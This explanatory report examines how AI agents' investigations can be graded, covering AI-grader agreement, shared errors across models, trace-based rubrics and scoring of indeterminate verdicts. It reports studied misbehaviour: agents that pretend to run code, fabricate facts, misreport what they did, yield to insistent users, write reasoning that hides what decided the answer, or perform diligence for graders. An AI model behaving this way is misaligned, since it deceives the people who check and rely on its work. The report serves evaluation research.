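Agreement between experts is a useful benchmark for how well AI graders agree with them. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the kappa between AI graders and the combined judgment of five experts was between 0.77 and 0.84. On each of the three criteria, it fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The two experts in the HERA study disagreed about a third of the time, so an AI grader that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with the other that often.

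The weakest results are for essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 AI graders with human markers on 2,377 essays and found correlations of only 0.47 to 0.56. On one exam with a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient AI graders were 219 points apart. Averaging repeated runs made a grader more consistent with itself but did not bring it up to human accuracy. Changing the model version could shift marks by up to 133 points, so when a company updates its AI grader, its investigations may suddenly appear to get better or worse.

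These studies use different tasks and statistics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scored research reports on many separate rubric items and found rank correlations of about 0.8 between its overall scores and experts' assessments of whole reports. This is some evidence against concluding from the essay results that AI graders are bad at judging a whole piece of work.

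Some published claims are too generous. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that an AI grader could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria for marking students' online research. The test was whether the group maintained its level of agreement after the swap. The researchers tried many combinations of model and prompt, and counted a criterion as a success if at least one combination passed. With enough combinations, some will pass by luck, and a company using an AI grader would have to choose one combination before seeing the results.

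### When graders share their mistakes

A grader who agrees with an expert is right only when the expert is, and a whole group can agree on a mistake. For instance, graders who all know that a case ended badly share hindsight bias. AI graders can also make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both answered an exam question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This matters for grading because a model will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, those graders overrated models weaker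 than themselves.

A majority vote can still be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

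Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses. Nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

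effective votes = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × error correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine graders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality should have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

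This formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but a higher correlation means that the graders provide less information, not that their average is more reliable. If nine graders' scores have a correlation of 0.39, Spearman-Brown gives their average a high reliability of 0.85. But if 0.39 is the correlation between their errors, the nine graders are only about as informative as two independent ones. Evaluators can tell which kind of correlation they have only if they know some of the right answers or make assumptions that let them estimate accuracy from agreement.

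People share mistakes too, though perhaps less. Kohli estimated that human panels on the same questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as what most people said. In forecasting, where answers can be checked against events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Kohli's panel included models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, but newer models may be no more independent if more accurate models make more similar errors.

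An obvious response is to choose graders from different companies. It helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each came from two different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real fall in correlation may achieve little. If two graders each wrongly pass a share p of bad investigations, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both pass is:

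p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two graders each pass 20% of bad investigations. If their errors were independent, both would pass only 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both pass 9.8%. Replacing one grader with an equally accurate model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but both would still pass 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each grader's error rate to 15% would reduce this further, to 6.8%.

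Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models that judged whether simple claims were true, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

Graders can also be made to agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts. Han and Kim found the parts of a rubric that their five AI graders disagreed about most, and had one of the five rewrite them more clearly. For news summaries, the graders' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose by 0.07. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change, so they had apparently come to interpret the rubric more like one another but no more like the experts. For medical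 conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Disagreement between AI graders is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when it was not, so a company with few human reviewers should send them the disputed cases first. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the investigations that every AI grader passed, because they will never find the mistakes the graders share if they see only disputed cases.

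## How can an AI agent's investigation be graded from its record?

An AI agent works through software that can log everything it does, whereas a human investigator's notes usually leave a lot out. This log, called a trace, normally includes the agent's searches, the pages and files it opened, what it found there, its calculations, any messages it sent and its final report. Some traces also include reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

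For the phishing account, a trace might show that the agent opened the recipient list, looked up the company card and wrote its report without contacting the employer. A grader can learn all of this without knowing whether the user was a fraudster.

### What a grader can check in a trace

It is easiest to check whether the agent opened the sources it needed, as long as somebody has listed them. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that answered questions about hospital patients using the patients' records. It gave credit for a search that returned nothing, provided that the agent had looked for the right patient and period. This makes sense because an empty result can be evidence. For example, an agent must have searched a user's files for a letter of authorisation before it can count the absence of one as a finding.

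A grader can also check whether each claim in the report is supported by something the agent retrieved. Chatrath and colleagues had an AI model split each report into small claims and compare them with the evidence cited. Across 16 AI systems, the cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of the claims. It neither supported nor contradicted most of the rest. An agent can score well on this measure by saying very little, so the researchers also measured how many of the findings needed for a verdict appeared in the report. The systems covered 60% to 84% of them.

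A grader can also check an agent's claims about its own work against the trace. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pretended to run code or read a website. One agent had to add up the points scored by some racing drivers, but it only simulated the calculation. A reader of the agent's report could easily miss this, but the trace contains no record of any code running.

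Judging whether the agent looked for contrary evidence is harder. A grader can look for steps that might have counted against the explanation the agent favoured at the time. For example, if the agent leans towards fraud after seeing the outside addresses, it could test that explanation by asking the employer whether they belong to contractors, but not by looking up more examples of phishing. Because a trace records the order of events, the grader can also see whether the agent took such a step before it settled on a verdict, which a finished matrix of hypotheses can't show.

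To judge whether the agent stopped too early, a grader can ask whether any easy check it left undone could have changed the verdict. Counting steps is a poor substitute. The MIRAGE benchmark, by Sakib and colleagues, has an efficiency score that rewards agents for reaching the required pages early. A task's opening page earns half credit, and each step is worth 5% less than the one before. On the Wikipedia tasks, the small model Qwen-3 8B had the best efficiency score, 0.99, although it found no more of the required pages than it would have by staying on the opening page. Two steps on that page are enough to score 0.975 (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5).

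### Do graders do better when they can see the trace?

In an experiment at Amazon, Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, saved 72 runs by two agents that answer questions about a retailer's supply chain. A human expert labelled the runs and found at least one fault in 33 of them. The paper then compared two commercial and open-source grading tools built on AI models. One tool read the full trace. The other read the agent's answer and some added context, but not the data the agent had retrieved.

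| | Grader with the trace | Grader without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs caught | 30 of 33 | 29 of 33 |
| Sound runs wrongly flagged | 4 of 39 | 19 of 39 |
| Wrong or missing tools caught | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Cases with the same pass or fail on every repeat | 82% | 92% |

The grader without the trace caught nearly as many faulty runs, but it also flagged about half of the sound ones. It could not confirm the agent's figures, so it often treated correct figures as unsupported. A company using it to review investigations would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

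The two graders also differ in their instructions and scoring rules, so access to the trace may not explain the whole gap. But each caught 89% of the faults in database queries, which both could read. This suggests that what the graders could read mattered more than how they were designed.

The expert missed some faults too. Zhang and colleagues changed nine labels from pass to fail after an automated grader had flagged the runs. In four of those runs, the agent called a forecast "well-calibrated" when the data showed a consistent bias, and the expert, who didn't know the measure well, accepted the claim. Changing labels in response to the graders could make the graders look more accurate than they are, but leaving out those nine made little difference to the results. A human who grades an investigation of intent by reading a fluent report could make the same mistake.

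### What agents did in MIRAGE

Sakib and colleagues ran eight models on 115 of MIRAGE's 750 tasks: 35 on Wikipedia edits, 50 in the online shop and 30 on forum moderation. Each model did the tasks with and without hints.

In one shop task, a customer with 30 orders asks for a refund. She has returned half of what she bought, which looks like abuse, but the order notes show that every return was an exchange for a different size. In another, a customer asks for a refund without giving a reason, and the security log suggests that a thief has taken over the account. Someone reset the password through a proxy server, changed the shipping address and began spending four times as much as usual. The right action in the shop tasks is the one that follows from a company handbook the researchers wrote.

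The table gives the average scores without hints, followed by the change in percentage points when the agents had hints.

| | Wikipedia | Shop | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Reasoning | 37% | 31% | 26% |
| Decision | 54% | 41% | 65% |
| Investigation, change with hints | +3.2 | +16.0 | +9.0 |
| Reasoning, change with hints | +4.6 | +7.7 | +6.2 |
| Decision, change with hints | 0 | +11.4 | +7.9 |

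Sakib and colleagues write that agents' decisions outscored their reasoning in 22 of the 24 pairs of model and domain, though their table shows 21. One of the widest gaps was on forum tasks in which a picture contradicted the text of a post. The agents worked from the text of web pages, so they could not examine the pictures. Their reasoning scored 1.5%, but their decisions scored 64%. They evidently got many decisions right from surface clues.

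But the two scores are on different scales. An agent can pick the right action from a short list by luck, and it earns 0.8 for an acceptable substitute. To score on reasoning, it has to cite specific facts. On Wikipedia, Qwen-3 235B scored 62% for decisions and 37% for reasoning. Without the credit for substitutes, its decision score falls to 34%, and the gap disappears. The gap in the forum tasks is too large to explain this way, but a count of 21 or 22 pairs makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

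Sakib and colleagues also report that agents fabricated facts in 12.6% of runs. The rate was probably higher for agents working without hints, since it exceeded 12.6% in 21 of the 24 pairs and averaged about 20% across the tasks. A program extracted names, numbers and web addresses from the agent's reasoning and counted as fabricated any that appeared in neither the pages the agent had visited nor the answer key. This rough method may count a correct sum as a fabrication if the total appears on no page, and it will miss a lucky guess that matches the answer key. A grader of a real case has no answer key and would correctly treat that guess as unsupported.

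The hints suggested where agents should look, such as in a user's actual comments. For each model, the researchers reported the better result from two kinds of hint, which somewhat exaggerates the gains. Still, the shop and forum results suggest that many agents could find and use the evidence but didn't think to look for it.

On Wikipedia, hints did not improve decisions on average, and five of the eight models got worse. Sakib and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to overrule a convincing first impression even after finding evidence against it. A simpler explanation is that most agents had found little new evidence to act on, since investigation scores rose by only 3.2 points. The sample is also small enough that Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of 10.9 points amounts to about four tasks.

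The researchers also tested whether agents would stand by a correct decision against a guilty user after receiving an appeal in which the user protested their innocence. The GPT model reversed 60% of its correct decisions and the Gemini model 52%. Agents almost never fully corrected a wrong decision after receiving good evidence from a third party. Newer models may do better, but graders should still look for these failures in a trace. If the agent investigating the phishing account switches from "fraud" to "testing", the grader should check whether the agent had received new evidence or the user had only become more insistent.

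### Required and prohibited steps in CliniCARE-Bench

CliniCARE-Bench consists of 25 questions that hospital auditors might ask, each applied to 30 patients, for 750 cases. One question is whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's records and the relevant medical guidelines, then answers yes, no, or indeterminate.

For each question, clinicians wrote between four and nine required steps and between three and eight prohibited ones, and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. The prohibited steps are shortcuts, such as treating the time when a doctor ordered a scan as the time of the scan itself. An AI grader reads the report together with the trace. If the agent describes a step in its report, it earns credit only if the trace confirms it. The score is:

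process score = (weight of required steps taken − weight of prohibited steps taken) ÷ total weight of required steps

Suppose the required steps have a total weight of 10. An agent that takes required steps worth 8 and one prohibited step worth 2 scores (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. A negative result counts as zero.

Average process scores ranged from 56% to 82% across the 16 systems, and verdict accuracy ranged from 65% to 76%. More tool calls did not guarantee a better investigation. GPT-5.4-mini typically made 42 tool calls per case and GPT-5.6 Luna only 18, yet they were almost equally accurate and Luna's process score was 10 points higher.

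Chatrath and colleagues also calculated defect-free accuracy, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited step. It was between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points lower than plain accuracy. The added condition can only lower the score, but the size of the drop varied enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.5 fell from 76.1% to 71.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7%, close to the leaders, to 57.9%, because about one in five of its correct verdicts involved a prohibited step.

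One case shows why defect-free accuracy isn't enough by itself. A patient with liver disease came in with confusion and fluid in the abdomen, and the systems had to identify what had triggered the confusion. An infection in the fluid was a possible cause, but nobody had sampled it, so the correct verdict was that the data were lacking. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of those claimed there was no infection, which was a prohibited step.

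The three systems that reached the correct verdict took none of the required steps and had process scores of zero. They also took no prohibited steps, so they count as fully successful under defect-free accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only system to earn credit for pointing out that nobody had followed up an important possible cause, but it still answered "no". A company that wants to know whether an agent investigated properly therefore needs the process score as well as defect-free accuracy.

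### Where the reference verdicts came from

The "correct" verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench came mostly from AI models. Three models each examined every case, using detailed decision rules that clinicians had approved, and the majority verdict became the reference. The models were unanimous on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. On the other 11, they gave three different verdicts, and clinicians decided.

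Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 75 cases. They agreed with the reference verdict in all 46 unanimous cases that could be compared, but in only 18 of the 24 that had split two to one. If the reference is wrong in the same quarter of all split cases, it is wrong in about 46 cases, or 6% of the benchmark. That is more than the gap between any two neighbouring systems in the ranking, which was never over 2 points, so their exact order means little.

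The unanimous cases may contain more errors than the review could reveal. The clinicians read the three models' reports, not the patient's full record, so they could easily overlook something that all three models had missed. GPT-5.5 helped set the reference verdicts and was the main AI grader, but it was also one of the 16 systems being compared, and it came first for accuracy. The researchers used several graders to check the process scores, but a different set of models might have produced a different winner.

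The process score doesn't use the reference verdict, which makes it more useful for a case like the phishing account. A grader can't calculate defect-free accuracy there but can still count the prohibited steps.

### Are medical audits a fair comparison?

An auditor of medical records and an investigator of intent both work after the event, from records that other people made for other purposes. They have to put scattered entries in order, reconcile conflicting ones and notice what is missing, and even then the records may never settle the question.

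One of the 25 questions is about a doctor's intent. The agent compares the drugs a patient took at home with the list the patient received on leaving hospital. If a drug is missing from the list, the doctor may have stopped it deliberately or forgotten it. The agent should report an error only if the omission was unintended, and should refer the case to a human if the record doesn't show what the doctor intended. The systems gave the correct verdict in 66% of these cases on average.

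Doctors are supposed to record their reasons, and they rarely do so to fool an auditor. A fraudster, however, may invent evidence because an investigator will look for it. A rubric borrowed from medicine might therefore give an agent full credit for finding a letter of authorisation, even if the agent never checked whether the letter was forged.

Medicine also has agreed standards for many questions. For example, a common test for kidney injury is whether creatinine in the blood has risen by at least 0.3 mg per decilitre, or to 1.5 times the patient's normal level. No guideline specifies how many outside addresses make a phishing test suspicious. However, an agent investigating the phishing account may be able to write to the employer, while an agent auditing old records can't collect new evidence. A rubric for investigations of intent should therefore give more weight to contacting people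 who can confirm or contradict the user's story.

### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it a "corrupt success" when an agent gets the right result by improper means. They studied AI agents that handled customer service for a shop and an airline, with another AI model playing the customer. The original test mainly checked results, such as whether the right booking ended up in the database. The researchers also checked whether the agent:

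- followed the company's rules
- described those rules correctly
- reported accurately what it had found
- did what it said it had done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

A run with even one violation no longer counted as a success. This disqualified about 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral Large 3's successes on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, Mistral had led Kimi K2 Thinking by 68% to 61%, but under this rule Kimi led by 27% to 16%.

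An AI grader, GPT-5, found the violations. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% of them. This shows that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also graded some of its own runs.

These percentages also mix serious violations with minor ones. Ignoring a customer's question disqualifies a run, just as issuing a forbidden refund does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. For investigations of intent, it seems reasonable to fail an agent outright for inventing evidence, but not for leaving a small question unanswered.

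### A rubric for the phishing account

A short rubric in the style of CliniCARE-Bench might look like this:

| Step | Weight |
|---|---|
| *Required* | |
| Compared the recipients' addresses with the employer's | 2 |
| Tried to confirm the authorisation with someone other than the user | 2 |
| Looked for evidence against the explanation it favoured | 2 |
| Found out which company's card paid for the account | 1 |
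| Reported what it could not find out | 1 |
| *Prohibited* | |
| Claimed to have made a check that is not in the trace | −2 |
| Treated the user's word as proof of authorisation | −2 |
| Treated the request for a login page as strong evidence of fraud | −1 |

Suppose an agent compares the addresses, traces the card and reports what it could not find out, but treats the login page as strong evidence of fraud. It scores (4 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.375. If it had also written to the employer, it would score 0.625. If it had only claimed to have written to the employer, it would score 0.125. Inventing a check therefore lowers the score more than leaving it out. The scores do not depend on whether the user was a fraudster.

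An agent can take every required step and still reason badly. Gritta and colleagues found this when they gave agents a checklist for a question about racing results. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 on the checklist but got the wrong answer because it made a mistake about which drivers qualified. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored only 84, losing points for adding a few numbers without a code tool, which counted on the checklist as a serious omission.

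A rubric writer can reduce this problem by specifying what the agent has to establish rather than which tool it has to use. "Compared the recipients' addresses with the employer's" is a better criterion than "opened the recipient list", because an agent could open the list and learn nothing from it. The first wording also allows for different methods, such as reading the list directly or writing a short program to sort the addresses.

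Even careful test designers overlook legitimate solutions, and Cao and colleagues found airline tasks that penalised agents for using them. Graders of real investigations should therefore let a human override the rubric when an agent has established the required fact in another way. They should also drop any step that doesn't apply, such as comparing addresses against a list when there is no list.

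Sakib and colleagues tried to show that their choice of required pages made no difference. They removed one page at a time from each list, recalculated the scores and averaged the results. The ranking of models stayed the same, but it had to, because the average of those scores always equals the original score. The ranking also held in a more informative test, in which they added neighbouring pages to the lists.

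### When agents perform for the grader

A company that uses a rubric to train or choose its agents may end up with agents that are good at looking diligent. Such an agent might open the recipient list and write to the employer in every case, then ignore whatever it learned. None of these benchmarks trained agents on its own rubric, so their results don't show how serious the problem would become. Keeping some of the rubric secret would help, but agents could still learn habits that graders tend to reward.

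A better test is to change the evidence and run the investigation again. For example, the grader could replace the outside addresses with the employer's own. If the agent opens the new list and reaches the same verdict with the same confidence, it probably wasn't using the list.

The grader needs several runs with each version of the evidence to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation, because an agent can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of their cases, and each system gave the same verdict all three times in only 69% to 80% of cases.

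### Does the stated reasoning explain the verdict?

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot detect an agent that reaches a correct result through bad reasoning. They suggest recording the model's reasoning in the trace. This helps only if the recorded reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the verdict.

An AI model's written reasoning is often an incomplete account of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and an exam question is simpler than an investigation, but the experiment shows that a model can give a plausible argument for an answer while leaving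 out what decided it.

Chatrath and colleagues avoid part of this problem by grading only the report and the logged actions, not the model's private reasoning. This is sensible because a trace is much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. But the report also contains reasons, and those may be unfaithful too. An agent could accurately cite the recipient list and the company card even though the user's foreign name decided the verdict.

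A grader can test for this by rerunning the agent with only the name changed. Suppose the agent reaches a verdict of fraud in 6 of 20 runs with an English name and in 14 of 20 with a Nigerian one. If the name made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The grader would then have good reason to think the name influenced the verdict, even if no report mentioned it and every claim in the reports was true.

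## How should a verdict be scored when the evidence does not settle intent?

Whether a verdict is true is a separate question from how well the evidence supports it. In the phishing case, Bayes' rule gave a 44% probability of fraud and a 55% probability of authorised testing. An investigator who writes "the user is a fraudster" or "the user is an honest tester" may turn out to be right, but the evidence supports neither claim. The best-supported verdict is an indeterminate one. The grader has to decide how much credit to give it, since an investigator who calls every hard case indeterminate will never be wrong.

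Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score inconclusive findings. An examiner who compares two fingerprints or two fired cartridge cases can report a match, no match, or an inconclusive result. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) argue that an inconclusive finding is neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner has made no claim about where the marks came from. They imagine a useless method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair, which would have the same 0% error rate as a method that is always right.

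How a grader scores inconclusive findings can greatly change an error rate. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs that don't match, wrongly calls 2 of them a match, correctly rules out 58 and finds 40 inconclusive. The wrong calls are 2% of all pairs. The error rate rises to 3.3% if the grader leaves out the inconclusive pairs, as a council of US presidential science advisers suggested in 2016, and to 42% if the grader counts them as errors.

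In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues answer a critic who said their study of handwriting examiners had in effect counted inconclusive findings as correct. They correctly note that these findings didn't raise the examiners' rates of correct decisions. The critic still has a point, because each inconclusive finding lowers the error rate, as the gap between 3.3% and 2% shows.

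Swofford and colleagues instead want researchers to publish how often examiners reached each of the three findings, separately for matching and non-matching pairs. An inconclusive finding can then serve as evidence. Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, support dividing the share of matching pairs that receive a finding by the share of non-matching pairs that receive it. If reviewers at an AI company reached an indeterminate verdict for 20% of fraudsters and 40% of honest testers, that verdict would favour honest testing over fraud by 2 to 1.

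Nobody can fill in such a table for real accounts without knowing which users were fraudsters. But a grader can still check whether the examiner followed the procedure that defines the method, which Swofford and colleagues call method conformance. That requires a written rule for when a case is indeterminate. Without one, investigators can call more cases indeterminate whenever they like. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that when an examiner sets two cut-off points and gives no answer for anything between them, the hard cases drop out and the remaining answers look very accurate.

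### Missing evidence and ambiguous evidence

An investigator may be unable to decide because evidence is missing, or because the evidence is complete but supports both answers. CliniCARE-Bench, the test on hospital records, has a separate verdict for each, alongside yes and no.

The phishing verdict is indeterminate for lack of evidence, because nobody has asked the employer. Suppose the employer replies that it did hire the user to run a test but doesn't recognise the outside addresses. The evidence is then ambiguous, because the user may have included contractors without telling anyone or may be using a real job as cover for a theft.

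If evidence is missing, the investigator should name it in the report, and the grader should check whether the investigator tried to get it. If the evidence is ambiguous, the investigator should describe the competing interpretations and explain why further searching is unlikely to help.

AI systems can handle one kind of case and fail at another. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models, all now old, on questions with adequate, absent or conflicting evidence. When told to abstain if the evidence was inadequate, GPT-4o stopped answering questions it should have declined, but it also declined 10% of those it could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered some questions on which the evidence conflicted. A system that always abstained would score 100% on the paper's separate set of 100 questions with no evidence, so a test of judgment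 also needs answerable cases.

### Penalising guesses and needless abstention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule that discourages both guessing when unsure and abstaining when confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is how confident a model should be before it answers. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − 3(1 − p) points by answering, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't know" only if p is above 0.75.

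The numbers can vary as long as the grader knows what threshold they imply. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from stored documents, takes off 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold 0.8. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when 2p − 1 is more than 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7.

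All of these schemes need an answer key. When intent is unknown, a grader can instead estimate from the evidence how likely each hypothesis is, then calculate the score each verdict would earn on average. The table shows these scores for the phishing case with a threshold of 0.75. The last column assumes that only 1% of honest testers, rather than 5%, have outside addresses on their lists.

| Verdict | Fraud 44%, testing 55% | Fraud 80%, testing 20% |
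|---|---|---|
| Fraud | −1.24 | 0.20 |
| Authorised testing | −0.80 | −2.20 |
| Indeterminate | 0 | 0 |

The original evidence doesn't justify either definite verdict. An investigator who says "indeterminate" gives up 0.2 points when the probability of fraud is 80% and 0.8 points when it is 95%, so the penalty for needless abstention grows as the evidence gets clearer. The weakness is that the grader's own probabilities may be wrong. Graders should at least work them out before seeing the verdict, so that the verdict doesn't influence their estimates.

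Telling an AI investigator the rule may not make it follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions along with a stated threshold. Adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have made them abstain more, lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models evidently responded to the wording rather than the threshold.

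The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Larger models may do better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answered. A company whose AI investigator returns many indeterminate verdicts should therefore check which cases the investigator declines to decide before concluding that it is cautious.

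### Separating belief from action

A company has to do something about an account even when the verdict is indeterminate, because leaving it open is also a decision. Let p be the probability of fraud. If the company acts, it does so wrongly with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't act, it misses a fraud with probability p. The expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful action
- not acting: p × cost of a miss

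Acting is cheaper when p exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrongful action ÷ (cost of a wrongful action + cost of a miss)

The harms can be measured in any unit, since only their ratio matters. Suppose that suspending an honest tester does 1 unit of harm, because the tester loses a few days' work, and leaving a fraudster alone does 3. The threshold for suspension is then 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. The probability of fraud is 44%, so the company should suspend the account, even though the user is more likely to be a tester than a fraudster. Reporting an honest tester to the police is much worse. If it does 10 units of harm, the threshold for reporting is 10 ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.77, and the company should not report the user.

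This separation lets a grader find the source of a bad decision. Suppose three investigators each refer the phishing user to the police, and the grader accepts 44% as the probability and 10 and 3 as the losses.

| Investigator | Probability of fraud | Cost of wrongful referral | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Where they differ from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 | 3 | 77% | Probability |
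| B | 44% | 2 | 3 | 40% | Costs |
| C | 44% | 10 | 3 | 77% | Arithmetic |

C made a mistake, since 44% is below C's own threshold. A may have used the 1% figure for honest testers with outside addresses. B read the evidence the same way the grader did but cares less about harm to innocent users. B should lose marks only if the company had decided in advance how serious each kind of wrong verdict is. The company should do this, because otherwise each user's treatment depends on who reviews the account.

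The harm estimates are guesses, and some people will object to quantifying the harm of a police visit. But an investigator who refers a user at a 44% probability of fraud has compared the harms anyway, because the referral makes sense only if missing a fraudster is at least 1.27 times as bad as reporting an honest tester (0.56 ÷ 0.44). The grader can ask whether the investigator would defend that ratio.

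Errors in the probability also matter more for some actions than for others. The company should suspend the account whether the chance of fraud is 44% or 80%, so it doesn't need to know how many honest testers write to outsiders before doing that. It does need to know before referring the case to the police, because 80% is just above the threshold for a referral and 44% is below it.

The formula compares only two options, but there is often a third, which is to find out more. Suspending the account has an expected loss of 0.56 × 1 = 0.56, and leaving it open has one of 0.44 × 3 = 1.32. If an email to the employer would settle the matter immediately, it would be worth sending as long as the loss from sending it was less than 0.56. A grader can use this threshold to judge an investigator who reported that evidence was missing and did nothing further.

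### Scoring against a panel's spread of opinion

The grader's probability is only one person's opinion. A medical exam called the script concordance test uses a panel of experts and keeps their disagreements. Each item has a short case, a proposed diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The examinee rates how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the merit of the treatment, on a scale from −2 (much lower) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much higher). The panel members answer the same items individually.

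*Script Concordance Tests*, a set of guidelines for writing such exams, gives the usual scoring formula:

credit = panel members who chose the answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

In a phishing item, an investigator might suspect fraud and then learn that a verified company card paid for the account. The table shows this item's scores for two possible panels of 18 people. The first panel's numbers come from an example in the guidelines.

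| Effect on the probability of fraud | First panel | Credit | Second panel | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.67 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.83 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |

An examinee's total score is their average credit, expressed as a percentage. The method suits questions of intent because it requires neither a ground truth nor agreement among experts. It also tests how people weigh a single clue, which a final verdict may not show.

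But Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, conclude that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended". One of their objections is that partial credit makes the scoring key illogical. In the second panel, for example, someone who thinks the card makes fraud less likely gets full marks, and someone who thinks it makes fraud more likely gets 0.83, although they read the evidence in opposite ways. Perhaps the second person suspects a stolen card, but we can't tell from the score whether either of them had a good reason.

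Lineberry and colleagues also found that claims about the test's reliability were premature. Most studies had measured how consistently the items ranked examinees, not whether a different panel or a second sitting would have changed the scores.

Their most damaging finding is that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers in the middle. When they re-analysed the scores from one exam, a person who answered 0, the midpoint, to every item would have beaten most of the people who took it. An investigator who thought that no evidence ever mattered would therefore have received a good mark. That was only one exam, and other panels may be harder to exploit, but anyone who uses this method should calculate what a person who always chose 0 would score.

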